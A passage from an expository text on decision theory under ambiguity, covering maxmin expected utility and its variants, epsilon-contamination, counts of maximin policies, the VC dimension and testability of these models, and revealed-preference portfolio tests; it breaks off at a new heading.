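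Brafman and Tennenholtz objected that most of Savage's acts are fictitious. The objection is stronger here, because the agent has to rank every assignment of lotteries to states. Machina and Siniscalchi list later versions of the theorem that don't use lotteries but require a rich set of outcomes instead.

### From the axioms to a set of priors

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a preference relation satisfies the first five axioms exactly when some utility function $u$ and some closed, convex set of priors $C$ represent it. A convex set contains every average of its members, and a closed set includes its boundary. The harder half of the proof constructs $u$ and $C$ from the preferences.

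The proof starts with the constant acts. Among these, certainty independence amounts to the full independence axiom, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives a utility function for lotteries. Continuity and monotonicity imply that every other act is exactly as good as some constant act, whose utility can serve as the value of the original act.

By monotonicity, the value of an act depends only on the list of utilities it gives across the states. For the bet on black, with the colours in the order red, black, yellow, the list is (0, 1, 0). Write $I(a)$ for the value of a list $a$. The axioms give $I$ these properties:

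- If $a$ is at least as high as $b$ in every state, then $I(a)\ge I(b)$. This follows from monotonicity.
- Multiplying a list by a positive number multiplies its value by that number, and adding a constant $c$ in every state adds $c$ to its value. Both follow from certainty independence.
- $I(a+b)\ge I(a)+I(b)$. If $a$ and $b$ have the same value, uncertainty aversion makes the half-and-half mixture at least as good as either, so $I(\tfrac12a+\tfrac12b)\ge\tfrac12I(a)+\tfrac12I(b)$, and doubling both sides gives the result. If one of them has a lower value, we can add a constant to make the values equal, apply the same argument, and subtract the constant again.

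The priors come from geometry. Take any list $b$ with a positive value and rescale it to have a value of 1. The lists worth more than 1 form a convex set. Another convex set contains the lists that are nowhere above the rescaled $b$, the lists that are nowhere above 1, and all mixtures of these. The two sets don't overlap, so a flat surface separates them, just as a straight line can separate two convex shapes on a page. The surface corresponds to a weight for each state. Gilboa and Schmeidler show that the weights are never negative and add up to 1, so they are a prior $P_b$. Under this prior,

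$$E_{P_b}[b]=I(b)\qquad\text{and}\qquad E_{P_b}[a]\ge I(a)\ \text{ for every list } a,$$

where $E_{P_b}$ is the expected value under $P_b$.

Let $C$ contain every prior obtained this way, together with their averages and limits. Every prior in $C$ gives a list an expected utility at least as high as the list's value, and at least one gives exactly that value, so the value is the minimum expected utility over $C$. (If a list's value isn't positive, we first add a constant to the list.) In the urn example, the bet on black produces the prior (1/3, 2/9, 4/9), and the bet on "red or yellow" produces (1/3, 4/9, 2/9).

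### What the choices reveal about the priors

The utility function is unique once its zero and unit are fixed, as in Savage's theorem. If the sixth axiom also holds, $C$ is the only closed, convex set of priors that represents the agent's preferences. Suppose another such set lacked one of the priors in $C$. Some act would then have a lower expected utility under that prior than under any prior in the other set. The act's worst-case expected utility would therefore be lower with $C$ than with the other set, so the two sets would give opposite rankings of the act and a sure result whose utility lies between those two values.

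This is a clear advantage over the maximin model, in which quite different tables can fit the same choices. Still, $C$ is unique only because it has to be convex. We can't tell from an agent's choices whether it considers only 20 and 40 black balls possible or every number in between as well, because the lowest expected utility always occurs at one end of the range.

The size of the set is also hard to interpret. Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, point out that a larger set can mean that the agent has less information or is more cautious with the information it has. Gilboa and Schmeidler allow two readings of the set. The priors can be the agent's own, extending the Bayesian idea of a single prior, or $C$ can list the distributions that are possible in a statistical problem, in which case the theorem supports Wald's minimax rule. The second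 reading takes the set as given, as Wald took his losses as given. An observer who sees only the choices ascribes the set to the agent, and can't assume that it matches what the agent believes.

### After the agent learns something

The theorem concerns preferences at one moment, while Brafman and Tennenholtz's policies cover every information set. To compare the two, we need a rule for how the priors change when the agent learns something. A common one is to update each prior separately by Bayes' rule.

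Suppose the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow. If 20 balls are black, the probability of black is 20/50, or 2/5. If 40 are black, it is 40/70, or 4/7. In the worst case, "black or yellow" is worth 2/5 and "red or yellow" is worth 3/7, so the agent prefers "red or yellow". If it learns instead that the ball is yellow, both bets win. But with no information, it prefers "black or yellow".

If "red or yellow" paid slightly more when the ball is yellow, that bet would be strictly better after either piece of news, but the agent would still choose the other bet beforehand. The agent's choices then break closure under unions for the disjoint information sets {red, black} and {yellow}, so no maximin table fits them, whatever values it uses. As with Hurwicz's rule, the agent can work out beforehand that it will wish it had chosen "red or yellow".

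So taking the worst case over priors lets us describe agents that the maximin model excludes, including some whose behaviour is hard to defend.

### When caution depends on the stakes

Suppose someone's best guess is that 40 of the 90 balls are black, but they have a slight worry that only 20 are. They handle the worry by working out the value of a bet both ways, adding 10 points of utility to the pessimistic figure because they don't take it entirely seriously, and going by the lower result:

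| Prize, in utility | Red | Black, best guess | Black, pessimistic | Value of black | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 15 | 20 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 20 | black |
| 180 | 60 | 80 | 40 + 10 = 50 | 50 | red |

People who follow a hunch when little is at stake but play safe when the prize is large violate certainty independence, because a bet with a prize of 45 is equivalent to a mixture that puts a weight of one quarter on the bet with the larger prize and the rest on a sure 0. Maxmin expected utility can't reproduce this switch. In each choice, both bets have the same prize, so the model always picks the one with the higher minimum probability of winning, whatever the size of the prize or the person's utility for money.

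Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, provide a model for such people. *Variational preferences* judge an act by

$$\min_{p}\big(E_p[u(f)]+c(p)\big),$$

where $c(p)$ is a penalty for taking the prior $p$ seriously. In the example, the penalty is 0 for the best guess and 10 for the pessimistic prior. If the penalty is 0 for every prior in $C$ and infinite for all others, we are back to maxmin expected utility.

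In a version that macroeconomists use, the penalty grows with the distance of $p$ from a reference prior. Machina and Siniscalchi note that if no act involves lotteries, this version ranks the acts exactly as expected utility would with a more risk-averse utility function. Steep penalties let expected utility imitate maximin in much the same way, and in both cases an observer needs known odds to tell the models apart.

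### Agents that seek ambiguity

Someone who likes ambiguity prefers black to red, and "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", which is the opposite of the usual pattern. Maxmin expected utility can still describe these choices if an observer fixes the probability of black at 1/3 and lets red vary between 2/9 and 4/9. Black is then worth 3/9 and red 2/9, while "red or yellow" is worth 6/9 and "black or yellow" 5/9. This set includes priors that conflict with the announcement that 30 of the balls are red, but the axioms don't rule them out.

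A better test uses a mixture. If the person is indifferent between black and yellow but prefers either of them to a half-and-half mixture of the two, those preferences violate uncertainty aversion, and no set of priors fits them.

The usual model for people with mixed attitudes is *α-maxmin*, which applies Hurwicz's compromise to expected utilities:

$$\alpha\min_{p\in C}E_p[u(f)]+(1-\alpha)\max_{p\in C}E_p[u(f)].$$

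If $C$ contains every possible mix of black and yellow, black is worth $(1-\alpha)\times\tfrac23$. This is more than red's 1/3 when $\alpha$ is below one half.

The extra parameter makes the model harder to interpret. With $\alpha=2/3$ and every mix possible, black is worth a third of 2/3, or 2/9. "Red or yellow" has a probability between 1/3 and 1, so it is worth

$$\tfrac23\times\tfrac13+\tfrac13\times1=\tfrac59.$$

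The other two bets have known odds and stay at 3/9 and 6/9. These are the values from the first table, where the agent was fully pessimistic but considered only 20 to 40 black balls. The two agents also agree about every other act. Machina and Siniscalchi discuss this case.

Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2021), in *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU*, work out exactly when two such models are equivalent. Take a model with weight $\alpha_2$ and set $C_2$, and let $\alpha_1$ be a smaller weight, still above one half. The matching set contains every combination $\gamma p+(1-\gamma)q$ of priors $p$ and $q$ from $C_2$, where

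$$\gamma=\frac{\alpha_1+\alpha_2-1}{2\alpha_1-1},$$

provided that all of these combinations are genuine probability distributions. For weights of 2/3 and 1, $\gamma$ is 2. The probability of black in the larger set is then $2p-q$, with $p$ and $q$ each between 2/9 and 4/9, so it runs from 0 to 2/3. In fact every weight from 2/3 to 1 fits the agent in the urn example, as long as the set shrinks to match. Hartmann (2021), in *α-Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, which gives axioms for every fixed $\alpha$ except one half, shows that the weights that fit always form a closed interval like this one.

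Frick and colleagues also show that models that predict the same initial choices can predict different ones after the agent learns something. After learning that the ball is not yellow, the fully pessimistic agent values black at 2/5, as before. For the agent with $\alpha=2/3$, the probability of black now lies between 0 and 2/3, so black is worth only 2/9. If offered a lottery with a 30% chance of the same prize, the first agent would keep the bet on black and the second would take the lottery. Because their earlier choices were the same, an observer who knew only those choices could not have predicted which agent would take the lottery.

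Frick and colleagues solve the problem by adding a second ranking, which contains only the comparisons that the agent finds uncontroversial. Together, the two rankings determine $\alpha$ and the priors. *Unanimity of two selves in decision making* (2024) also derives α-maxmin by completing an incomplete ranking. In both cases, the observer needs to know more than the agent's forced choices.

### When utility depends on the state

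If the outcomes are "sweater" and "no sweater", the person with the sweater violates monotonicity, even though it looks like the safest of the axioms. With no information about the weather, this person leaves the sweater at home, so they prefer "no sweater" for certain to "sweater" for certain. Monotonicity then requires them to like never having a sweater at least as much as having one only when it is cold. But they wear the sweater when they know that it is cold, so they would presumably prefer to have it then.

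This person's preferences are reasonable, since a sweater is worth more in the cold. A maximin table allows for this because it assigns a value to each action in each state, whereas $u$ gives an outcome the same utility in every state. *State-dependent expected utility* drops this restriction by replacing $u(f(s))$ with $u(s,f(s))$. Machina and Siniscalchi mention a model by Robert Nau that combines state-dependent preferences with attitudes to ambiguity.

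State-dependent utility alone doesn't explain Ellsberg's choices. Even if \$100 were worth more when the ball is black, winning on yellow would still add the same amount to both bets in the second pair and cancel out as before.

We could instead describe the outcomes more carefully, as comfortable, too cold or too hot. Monotonicity then seems reasonable again. But the agent would have to rank acts that leave the agent too hot whenever it snows, the sort of acts Brafman and Tennenholtz wanted to avoid.

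### How many numbers the model needs

With two states, a closed, convex set of priors is an interval, which two numbers describe. With three states, it is a region inside a triangle. A polygon with $k$ corners takes $2k$ numbers, there is no limit on $k$, and a region with a curved edge may have no finite list of corners. Unlike a maximin table, then, the model has no limit on its number of parameters once there are three states. Basu and Echenique (2020) prove in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories* that with three or more states, there are arbitrarily long lists of questions for which the model can fit every pattern of answers.

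One way to keep the model short is to restrict the shape of the set. Under *ε-contamination*, the agent has one main prior $p$ and gives a fixed weight $\varepsilon$ to the possibility that $p$ is completely wrong. The set contains every mixture $(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon q$, where $q$ can be any prior at all. The worst $q$ is certain of the worst state, so the value of an act is

$$V(f)=(1-\varepsilon)\,E_p[u(f)]+\varepsilon\min_s u(f(s)).$$

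This is a weighted average of expected utility and plain maximin. For twenty states, it takes 19 numbers for the main prior and one for $\varepsilon$, plus the utilities of the outcomes. Statisticians used contamination in the 1950s and 1960s. *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved* (2024) uses it as a special case of the priors in maxmin expected utility, and notes that the model can fit fewer observations when $\varepsilon$ is smaller. Nishimura and Ozaki (2002) give axioms for it in *An Axiomatic Approach to ε-contamination*.

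The restricted model can't explain Ellsberg's choices. Each of the four bets can lose, so the worst utility is always 0, and the value of a bet is $(1-\varepsilon)$ times its probability of winning under $p$. The agent therefore ranks the bets as an expected utility agent with the prior $p$ would, and no single prior fits the usual choices.

However, $q$ can be any prior, including one that contradicts what the agent knows. With $\varepsilon=1/3$ and equal probabilities in $p$, the probability of red ranges from 2/9 to 5/9, although the agent knows that it is 1/3. The probability of every event that is neither certain nor impossible has a range of width $\varepsilon$, so the model can't represent an agent who, as in Ellsberg's example, is surer of some probabilities than of others.

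The remedy is to limit $q$ to a set $\Delta$ of priors that are consistent with what the agent knows. In Ellsberg's case, $\Delta$ contains every prior that gives red 1/3. With $\varepsilon=1/3$ and equal probabilities in $p$, the probability of black starts at

$$\tfrac23\times\tfrac13+\tfrac13\times0=\tfrac29$$

and goes up to

$$\tfrac23\times\tfrac13+\tfrac13\times\tfrac23=\tfrac49,$$

which is the range we began with. Ellsberg proposed essentially this rule in 1961. On his account, people don't expect the worst, but they act as if it were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest. So a range of 20 to 40 black balls could describe someone who has ruled out all other numbers, or someone who has ruled out nothing and gives the worst case a weight of one third.

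Kopylov (2009), in *Choice deferral and ambiguity aversion*, shows how an observer could separate $\varepsilon$ from $\Delta$ by also learning which choices the agent is willing to make immediately when it could wait for more information. If the agent would rather wait than choose between red and black, it presumably thinks either could turn out to be the better bet. Unless the agent gives the worst case its full weight, the two kinds of choice together determine $p$, $\varepsilon$ and $\Delta$.

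If the facts of the problem determine $\Delta$, as the announcement about the red balls does, the model needs only one more number than expected utility. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) uses contamination in this way for statistical problems where data can settle some questions but not others. The agent has one probability distribution for what the data can settle, and contaminates only its beliefs about the rest. But if the observer has to infer $\Delta$ from choices, describing $\Delta$ can take as many numbers as describing $C$ did.

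Even when $\Delta$ is known, a single $\varepsilon$ sets the same degree of uncertainty for everything unknown. Suppose the 60 balls could be black, yellow or green, and the agent has good reason to think that about 20 are black but no idea how the rest divide. If $\Delta$ contains every possible mix, the probabilities of all three colours have ranges of the same width, $\tfrac23\varepsilon$. To describe an agent that is surer about black than about green, the observer would have to add parameters or choose a smaller $\Delta$.

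## How much the models forbid and how much data a test needs

A good fit is better evidence for a model if many other choices would have contradicted it. Plain maximin with two actions does well by this standard. With five states, it already excludes all but about one policy in two million, and a modest number of observations can refute it. Maxmin expected utility rules out few choices unless the shape of its set of priors is restricted.

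### Counting the policies that fit

Suppose an agent has two actions and is never indifferent between them. The number of policies that have a maximin table follows from Brafman and Tennenholtz's two-action theorem and its procedure for removing the states in rounds, though they don't give the count themselves.

All the states that drop out in the same round have the same right action, since otherwise one of them would override another. The right action also switches from one round to the next. A state that drops out in the second round survived the first only because some first-round state overrode it, and a state can only override one with a different right action. The same goes for later rounds. The groups of states, their order, and the right action for the first group therefore determine the whole policy. Every ordered grouping is possible with either action first, and each combination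 gives a different policy, because the procedure recovers the groups from the choices.

Three states can form one group in one way, two ordered groups in six ways and three ordered groups in six ways. That makes 13 groupings and 26 policies. In general, the number of ordered groupings of $n$ states is

$$A_n=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\binom{n}{k}A_{n-k},\qquad A_0=1,$$

because we can pick any $k$ states for the first group and then arrange the rest. Mathematicians call these the ordered Bell numbers. The number of maximin policies is $2A_n$:

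| States | All policies | Policies that adding up allows | Maximin policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 128 | 32 | 26 |
| 4 | 32,768 | 370 | 150 |
| 5 | 2,147,483,648 | 11,292 | 1,082 |

The third column is for agents that, like the commuter, add up scores. Each such policy corresponds to one region in the space of possible scores. Mathematicians call the planes that separate these regions the resonance arrangement, and *The Universality of the Resonance Arrangement and its Betti Numbers* (2020) gives 32 regions for three states.

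Adding up can produce every maximin policy in the table, and with three states it allows only six more. In all six, as in the commuter's policy, two states favour one action and the third favours the other, outweighing either of the two alone but not both together. There are six because any of the three states can be the odd one out, and it can favour either action.

The sceptic is right about the sweater. With three states, 26 of the 32 adding-up policies also fit maximin, so a maximin fit is weak evidence about whether the person is adding up. But with five states, fewer than one in ten adding-up policies fit maximin.

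With ten states there are 204,495,126 maximin policies, so specifying one takes 28 binary digits, compared with 1,023 for an arbitrary policy. With $n$ states, the number of digits grows roughly like $n\log n$ for maximin. *Root Cones and the Resonance Arrangement* (Gutekunst, Mészáros and Petersen, 2019) shows that it grows like $n^2$ for adding up.

These counts assume that every choice reveals a strict preference. If the observer could explain any choice as indifference, a table with the same value everywhere would fit any set of choices. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2019) makes the same point about preferences in general.

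### Near misses

The economist Reinhard Selten proposed measuring a model's restrictiveness by the share of possible data sets that it fits perfectly. For maximin with three states, that share is 26 out of 128. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) points out that a model that captures a clear regularity can get the same score as one that doesn't. Selten's measure also counts a miss by one choice the same as a miss by hundreds.

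Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, look instead at how well a model fits random hypothetical data. By that standard, maximin with three states is not very restrictive. Besides the policies it fits exactly, another 74 of the 128 differ from some maximin policy in only one of the seven choices. Across all 128, a policy differs from the nearest maximin policy in about one choice on average.

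With ten states, a policy consists of 1,023 choices. If each choice is made by tossing a coin, the chance that any maximin table matches even 65% of them is less than one in a hundred billion.

Fudenberg and colleagues draw their hypothetical data only from behaviour that meets some sensible restriction, such as preferring more money to less. For maximin, the adding-up policies are probably a fairer comparison than all conceivable policies, because nobody makes each choice by tossing a coin. The model becomes restrictive more slowly when compared with the adding-up policies.

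### A test with 55 choices

Since the choices in single states and pairs determine the whole maximin table, an observer can use them to test the model. With ten states there are 10 single states and 45 pairs, so 55 observations predict the other 968 choices. The test goes like this:

1. Record the agent's choice in each single state and each pair of states.
2. Wherever two states have the same right action, check that the agent takes it when either state is possible.
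3. Use the other pairs to work out which states override which, and check that overriding never goes round in a circle.
4. Sort the states into rounds, predict the remaining choices, and check as many as possible.

An agent can fail before the observer has predicted anything. The 55 answers have about 36 quadrillion possible combinations, and only about one in 176 million of these gets past step 3.

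An agent that adds up points always gets that far, so only the predictions can distinguish it from a maximin agent. Many of the 968 predictions don't help, because the first state on the list is possible in half of all information sets, and if its score is large enough, it alone determines the choice in those sets under either model. The most informative question is about one state together with every later state on the list that favours the other action. If the agent still takes the right action for the earlier state, that state's score exceeds all the opposing scores combined.

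If an agent that adds up points passes every question of this kind, maximin also predicts all its other choices correctly. With ten states, at most eight of these questions go beyond the pairs, so 63 well-chosen observations are enough to determine whether such an agent has a maximin table. The commuter faces only one such question, in which all three kinds of weather are possible, and fails it.

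We can also test the adding-up model with few observations. The commuter takes the bus when the weather may be calm or stormy and when it may be breezy or stormy, but cycles when all three are possible. If the commuter adds up points, these three choices determine the other four. *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions* (2026) finds that, for closely related rules, the smallest number of observations that can single out a rule equals the number of flat faces around the region of scores that produce it.

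### When the observer can't choose the questions

Often an observer has to make do with whatever situations come up. Rivest's algorithm for decision lists will still find a table that fits the recorded choices if there is one. Rivest also gives a bound, due to Blumer and colleagues, on how far to trust the result. Suppose that $N$ policies have a maximin table, and that the observer sees the agent's choices in $m$ randomly drawn situations. The chance that some maximin table fits all $m$ choices, and yet is wrong in more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of situations, is at most

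$$N(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

A table that is wrong more than a tenth of the time has less than a 90% chance of matching any one random choice, so it has less than a $0.9^m$ chance of matching all $m$ of them. Multiplying by $N$ bounds the chance that any such table matches them all. With ten states and 250 observations, this bound is below one in a thousand. With twenty states, 550 observations give the same guarantee, although there are more than a million information sets.

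The argument doesn't assume that the agent follows maximin, so if a table fits 250 random choices, the observer can expect it to predict well even if the agent chooses in some other way. This supports Brafman and Tennenholtz's "as if" reading. But the guarantee covers only new situations that arise in the same way as the recorded ones, and a table that is right 90% of the time could still be wrong in the rare situations that matter most.

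### The theorist and the editor

Basu and Echenique explain testing with a story about Alice, a theorist who wants to show that her theory is true, and Bob, a journal editor. Alice can't tamper with people's answers, but she designs the questionnaire. When she reports that her theory fits all the answers, Bob wonders whether any answers could have contradicted it.

The *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* of Alice's theory is the length of the longest questionnaire for which the theory fits every possible pattern of answers. Any longer questionnaire, even one Alice designs herself, has at least one pattern of answers that would refute the theory.

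For maximin with two actions, the VC dimension is the number of states. Alice can ask what the agent would do in each single state, and a maximin table can fit any answers. No larger set of questions has this property. If there are more questions than states, some of them always form two separate collections in which each state appears as often in one as in the other, perhaps after we count some questions more than once. For instance, $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3,4\}$ mention the same states as $\{1,3\}$ and $\{2,4\}$. An agent that adds up scores can't choose $a$ throughout one collection and $b$ throughout the other, because the scores have the same total in both. A maximin agent can't either, since adding up scores can reproduce all its strict choices. With ten states, maximin therefore rules out some pattern of answers to any 11 questions, which is enough for Bob.

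Basu and Echenique study a different kind of question, in which the agent chooses between two acts that pay some amount in each state. They assume that the agent is risk neutral, so the payoffs are also utilities and only the agent's beliefs are unknown. Their results differ enormously from model to model:

| Model | Growth with the number of states | Questions needed, 10 states | Questions needed, 20 states |
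|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | linear | 11 | 21 |
| Choquet expected utility | exponential | more than 250 | more than 180,000 |
| Maxmin expected utility | infinite from three states | no number is enough | no number is enough |

For expected utility, they put the VC dimension at $n$, the number of states. Their proof that it is no lower uses $n$ questions, each asking whether a given state has a probability of at least $1/n$. The proof needs every combination of answers to be possible, but the answers can't all be no, because the probabilities would then add up to less than 1. The correct VC dimension is $n - 1$, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and so only $n - 1$ of them are free. The difference hardly matters in practice.

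Choquet expected utility, the rule for beliefs that needn't add up like probabilities, lets Alice's theory fit far more patterns of choices. With ten states, 252 events contain exactly five states. None of these events contains another, so the agent's belief in each can be above or below one half regardless of its beliefs in the others. Alice can offer one bet on each event that wins 50 cents if the event happens and loses 50 cents if it doesn't. Her theory can fit any combination of acceptances and refusals of these 252 bets. The dimension is still finite, though, and is at most 1,025 with ten states.

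### Why a set of priors can fit so much

Basu and Echenique prove the result for maxmin expected utility by constructing Alice's bets directly, but the idea is easier to see from the priors. With three states, every prior is a point in a triangle. Suppose we draw a circle inside the triangle and mark a thousand points on it. For each marked point, we can draw a straight line that separates it from the centre and all the other marked points. There is a bet with a negative expected payoff under the priors on that point's side of the line and a positive one under the priors on the other side.

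Alice asks the agent whether it would take each of these thousand bets. A maxmin agent refuses a bet if any of its priors lies on the losing side, and the marked point that accounts for one refusal doesn't affect the answers about other bets. So Alice can explain whatever the agent answers with a set made up of the centre, the marked points for the refused bets, and all their averages. A thousand answers are therefore no better evidence for the theory than one, and the same would be true with a million marked points.

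This construction fails with two states because the priors then lie on a line, so the set has only two endpoints and the VC dimension is 2. It still works with more than three states, since Alice can use bets that depend on only three of them.

The result also limits what an observer can learn. A theorem of Blumer and colleagues implies that a model must have a finite VC dimension for some fixed sample size to guarantee accurate predictions, whichever version of the model is true and however the questions arise. No such size exists for maxmin expected utility, and Basu and Echenique warn that the model can fit a large data set closely and still predict badly.

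### Three answers that would refute it

If a model has an infinite VC dimension, there are questionnaires of every length that can't refute it, but others may refute it easily. Basu and Echenique point out that even the theory that people have complete and transitive preferences has an infinite VC dimension, because Alice can ask about pairs that have no item in common. Yet someone who picks $a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$ and $c$ over $a$ refutes it in three choices, if we rule out indifference.

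Three choices can refute maxmin expected utility as well. Suppose a risk-neutral agent chooses as follows in Ellsberg's example:

| Offer | Choice |
|---|---|
| \$100 if the ball is black, or a sure \$30 | the bet |
| \$100 if the ball is yellow, or a sure \$30 | the bet |
| \$50 if the ball is black or yellow, or a sure \$25 | the sure \$25 |

The first two choices require every prior in the set to give black and yellow a probability of at least 30% each. Every prior then gives "black or yellow" at least 60%, so the last bet is worth at least \$30, and no set of priors is consistent with the agent turning it down.

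Bob would therefore do better to insist on good questions than on more questions. Basu and Echenique say that control over the questions can rescue the model, but that the observer must know precisely how the questions arise. Questions with more than two options may also help. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (Echenique 2019) describes tests in which people spend a budget on assets that each pay out in one state. Under maxmin expected utility, prices and quantities must move in opposite directions, with certain qualifications. The observer also learns more from each purchase than from a yes-or-no answer, because the person has passed over everything else they could afford.

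### Restricting the priors

Basu and Echenique's other remedy is to limit the sets of priors that the model may use. If no set may have more than a fixed number of corners, for example, the VC dimension is finite.

ε-contamination does much better than that. Its weights on expected utility and on the worst result add up to 1, so it amounts to expected utility with one extra state, in which every act pays its own worst result. By the argument for expected utility, the VC dimension is at most the number of real states, and 11 questions are again enough for ten states.

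The same holds if the known facts limit the contamination to a fixed set of priors and the extra state yields the act's lowest expected utility over that set. This version can explain Ellsberg's choices, so a model can allow for ambiguity aversion and still be about as easy to test as expected utility. The infinite VC dimension comes from leaving the shape of the set of priors open, and taking the worst case over priors does not by itself make the dimension infinite.

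Other research shows the same pattern. *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (2012) reports that no finite sample guarantees useful predictions of what consumers will buy if their utility can be any increasing function, but it gives efficient methods for some simple classes of utility functions. In models of choice over time, the VC dimension normally grows with the number of dates. *Learning Time Dependent Choice* (2018) shows that if the weights for all the dates are polynomials in a single parameter, the VC dimension grows only with the logarithm of their degree, regardless of the number of dates. But the number of parameters isn't a reliable guide, because some models with a single parameter have an infinite VC dimension.

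Plain maximin is the extreme case in which the set of priors contains every possible prior. If the payoffs are utilities, the observer has no parameters left to adjust, so a single choice can refute the model. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) makes the general point that a theory with completely fixed parameters is as restrictive as a theory can be, whatever its form.

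The contrast between the two worst-case models depends partly on what the observer may adjust. Brafman and Tennenholtz let the observer choose the values, while Basu and Echenique fix the utilities and let the observer choose the priors. Alice could use her trick even with plain maximin. If every question introduced two new actions, she could add two new rows to the table each time and never run into a contradiction. Maximin is easy to test when the same few actions come up in many information sets, as with the sweater.

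### Learning preferences in the long run

Later work is more encouraging about maxmin expected utility. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) assumes that the agent's preferences are continuous and that the agent never prefers an act that pays less in every state. It shows that an observer can then choose a sequence of experiments so that any preferences that meet these assumptions and fit all the choices so far get closer and closer to the true ones. The options in these experiments eventually come close to every possible act, and the observer eventually asks about every pair of options. If the agent follows maxmin expected utility, the observer's estimate of the set of priors also approaches the true set.

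This doesn't contradict Basu and Echenique. The observer eventually succeeds with each agent, but no fixed number of questions is enough for all agents, and the observer can't tell how many a particular agent will require.

*Recovering Utility* also considers agents who sometimes choose the option they like less. If their utilities don't change too sharply with the payoffs, the estimates still approach the truth, but the guaranteed rate depends on the VC dimension and gives no bound on the error if that is infinite. Even when it is finite, the guaranteed error shrinks very slowly. With ten states, halving it takes about a million times as many choices.

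## What experiments on human choices show

Most experiments on worst-case choice test maxmin expected utility rather than plain maximin. In the most demanding ones, people divide money between assets that pay out in different states, and researchers check whether any set of priors could explain their choices. Almost no one's choices can be explained this way. A bigger problem for maxmin expected utility is that the few people whose choices do fit it nearly always fit ordinary expected utility too.

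### Plain maximin

*The explanatory and predictive power of non two-stage-probability theories of decision making* (Hey and Pace, 2014) summarizes a 2010 experiment in which Hey and other colleagues asked people to make 162 choices between pairs of bets. They compared twelve theories and found little support for the older and simpler ones, including plain maximin and maximax.

That counts against maximin with values for amounts of money, but not against Brafman and Tennenholtz's model, in which the observer assigns a value to each action in each state. To test that model, an experimenter has to record the same person's choices in overlapping information sets and check whether they satisfy closure under unions. The portfolio experiments discussed here don't test it, because every state is still possible whenever people choose, and the model can fit any choices made in a single information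 set.

A direct test would be easy to run. An experimenter would put one red, one black and one yellow ball in a bag and offer a bet on a single draw that wins \$2 on red or black and loses \$3 on yellow. People would say whether they would take the bet if they knew the ball wasn't black, if they knew it wasn't red, and if they knew nothing about the draw. Someone who goes by the average payoff would refuse in the first two cases and accept in the third, like the commuter, and no maximin table fits those answers.

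### What a portfolio reveals about priors

Suppose one asset pays \$1 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, and another does the reverse. A portfolio written (6, 0) pays \$6 in state 1 and nothing in state 2. An observer records the prices and the purchase on several occasions, then checks whether some version of a model would have produced all the purchases. If so, the purchases are *rationalizable* by that model. Economists call this a revealed-preference test, and it doesn't require anyone to describe their beliefs.

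Chambers, Echenique and Saito (2016), in *Testing theories of financial decision making*, give a simple condition for maxmin expected utility when the investor is risk neutral. First scale each pair of prices so that they add up to 1. If $x^k$ is the portfolio that the investor bought at prices $p^k$, the purchases fit the model exactly when

$$p^k\cdot x^k \;\le\; p^l\cdot x^k \quad\text{for all observed } k \text{ and } l.$$

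In words, each portfolio must cost no more at the prices where the investor bought it than at any other observed prices. Here are three possible purchases:

| Portfolio | Prices when bought | Cost at (1/2, 1/2) | Cost at (1/3, 2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | (1/2, 1/2) | 2 | 2 |
| (6, 0) | (1/3, 2/3) | 3 | 2 |
| (4, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) | 2 | 4/3 |

An investor who bought (2, 2) and (6, 0) passes the test, but one who bought (4, 0) and (6, 0) fails because (4, 0) would have been cheaper at the other prices.

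No set of priors explains both purchases, because each implies a different lowest probability for state 1. Chambers and colleagues allow the investor to sell an asset short, which means taking its price now and promising to pay \$1 if its state occurs. If the investor's lowest probability for state 1 were above 1/2 and both assets cost the same, they would go beyond (4, 0) by selling the other asset short and buying more of the one that pays in state 1. If it were below 1/2, they would hold less of that asset. So (4, 0) implies a lowest probability of exactly 1/2. By the same reasoning, (6, 0) implies a lowest probability of exactly 1/3.

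The portfolio (2, 2) pays the same in both states, so choosing it implies only that 1/2 lies between the lowest and highest probabilities in the set, inclusive. A set that runs from 1/3 to 1/2 therefore explains both (2, 2) and (6, 0).

In general, if the condition holds, the observer can use the scaled prices and their averages as the priors. The lowest expected payoff of each purchased portfolio is then its cost at the scaled prices at which it was bought. With those prices as the prior, no other portfolio within the budget has a higher expected payoff, so no other portfolio can have a higher lowest expected payoff.

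Without short selling, the condition can wrongly reject an ordinary expected utility investor. For example, an investor who gives state 1 a 60% chance would spend everything on the better bargain both times, buying (4, 0) and then (6, 0). The condition therefore isn't suitable for experiments in which people can only divide up a fixed sum.

### Why ambiguity aversion doesn't show up

An investor who passes this test need not be averse to ambiguity. Chambers and colleagues prove that a much wider class of investors passes it. An investor will pass if a small change can always make them better off, and if adding a fixed sum to every payoff or multiplying every payoff by the same positive number does not change their ranking of portfolios. Neither condition concerns attitudes to ambiguity, yet some ambiguity-averse investor would have made the same purchases.

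This happens because uncertainty aversion requires that a mixture of two equally good acts be no worse than either one. Purchases show only the investor's favourite portfolio on each budget, so an observer cannot tell which portfolios the investor considers equally good. For risk-neutral investors, the test therefore checks only whether preferences stay the same after adding and rescaling, which is what certainty independence requires.

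If the investor may be risk averse, even the purchases of (2, 2) and (6, 0) do not distinguish the models. An expected utility investor who thinks the states equally likely would make both purchases if an extra dollar were worth half as much to them when they have \$6 as when they have nothing. This investor buys equal amounts of the two assets when they cost the same. When the asset for state 2 costs twice as much as the asset for state 1, they buy (6, 0), where an extra dollar in state 2 is worth exactly twice as much to them as one in state 1.

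### Allowing for risk aversion

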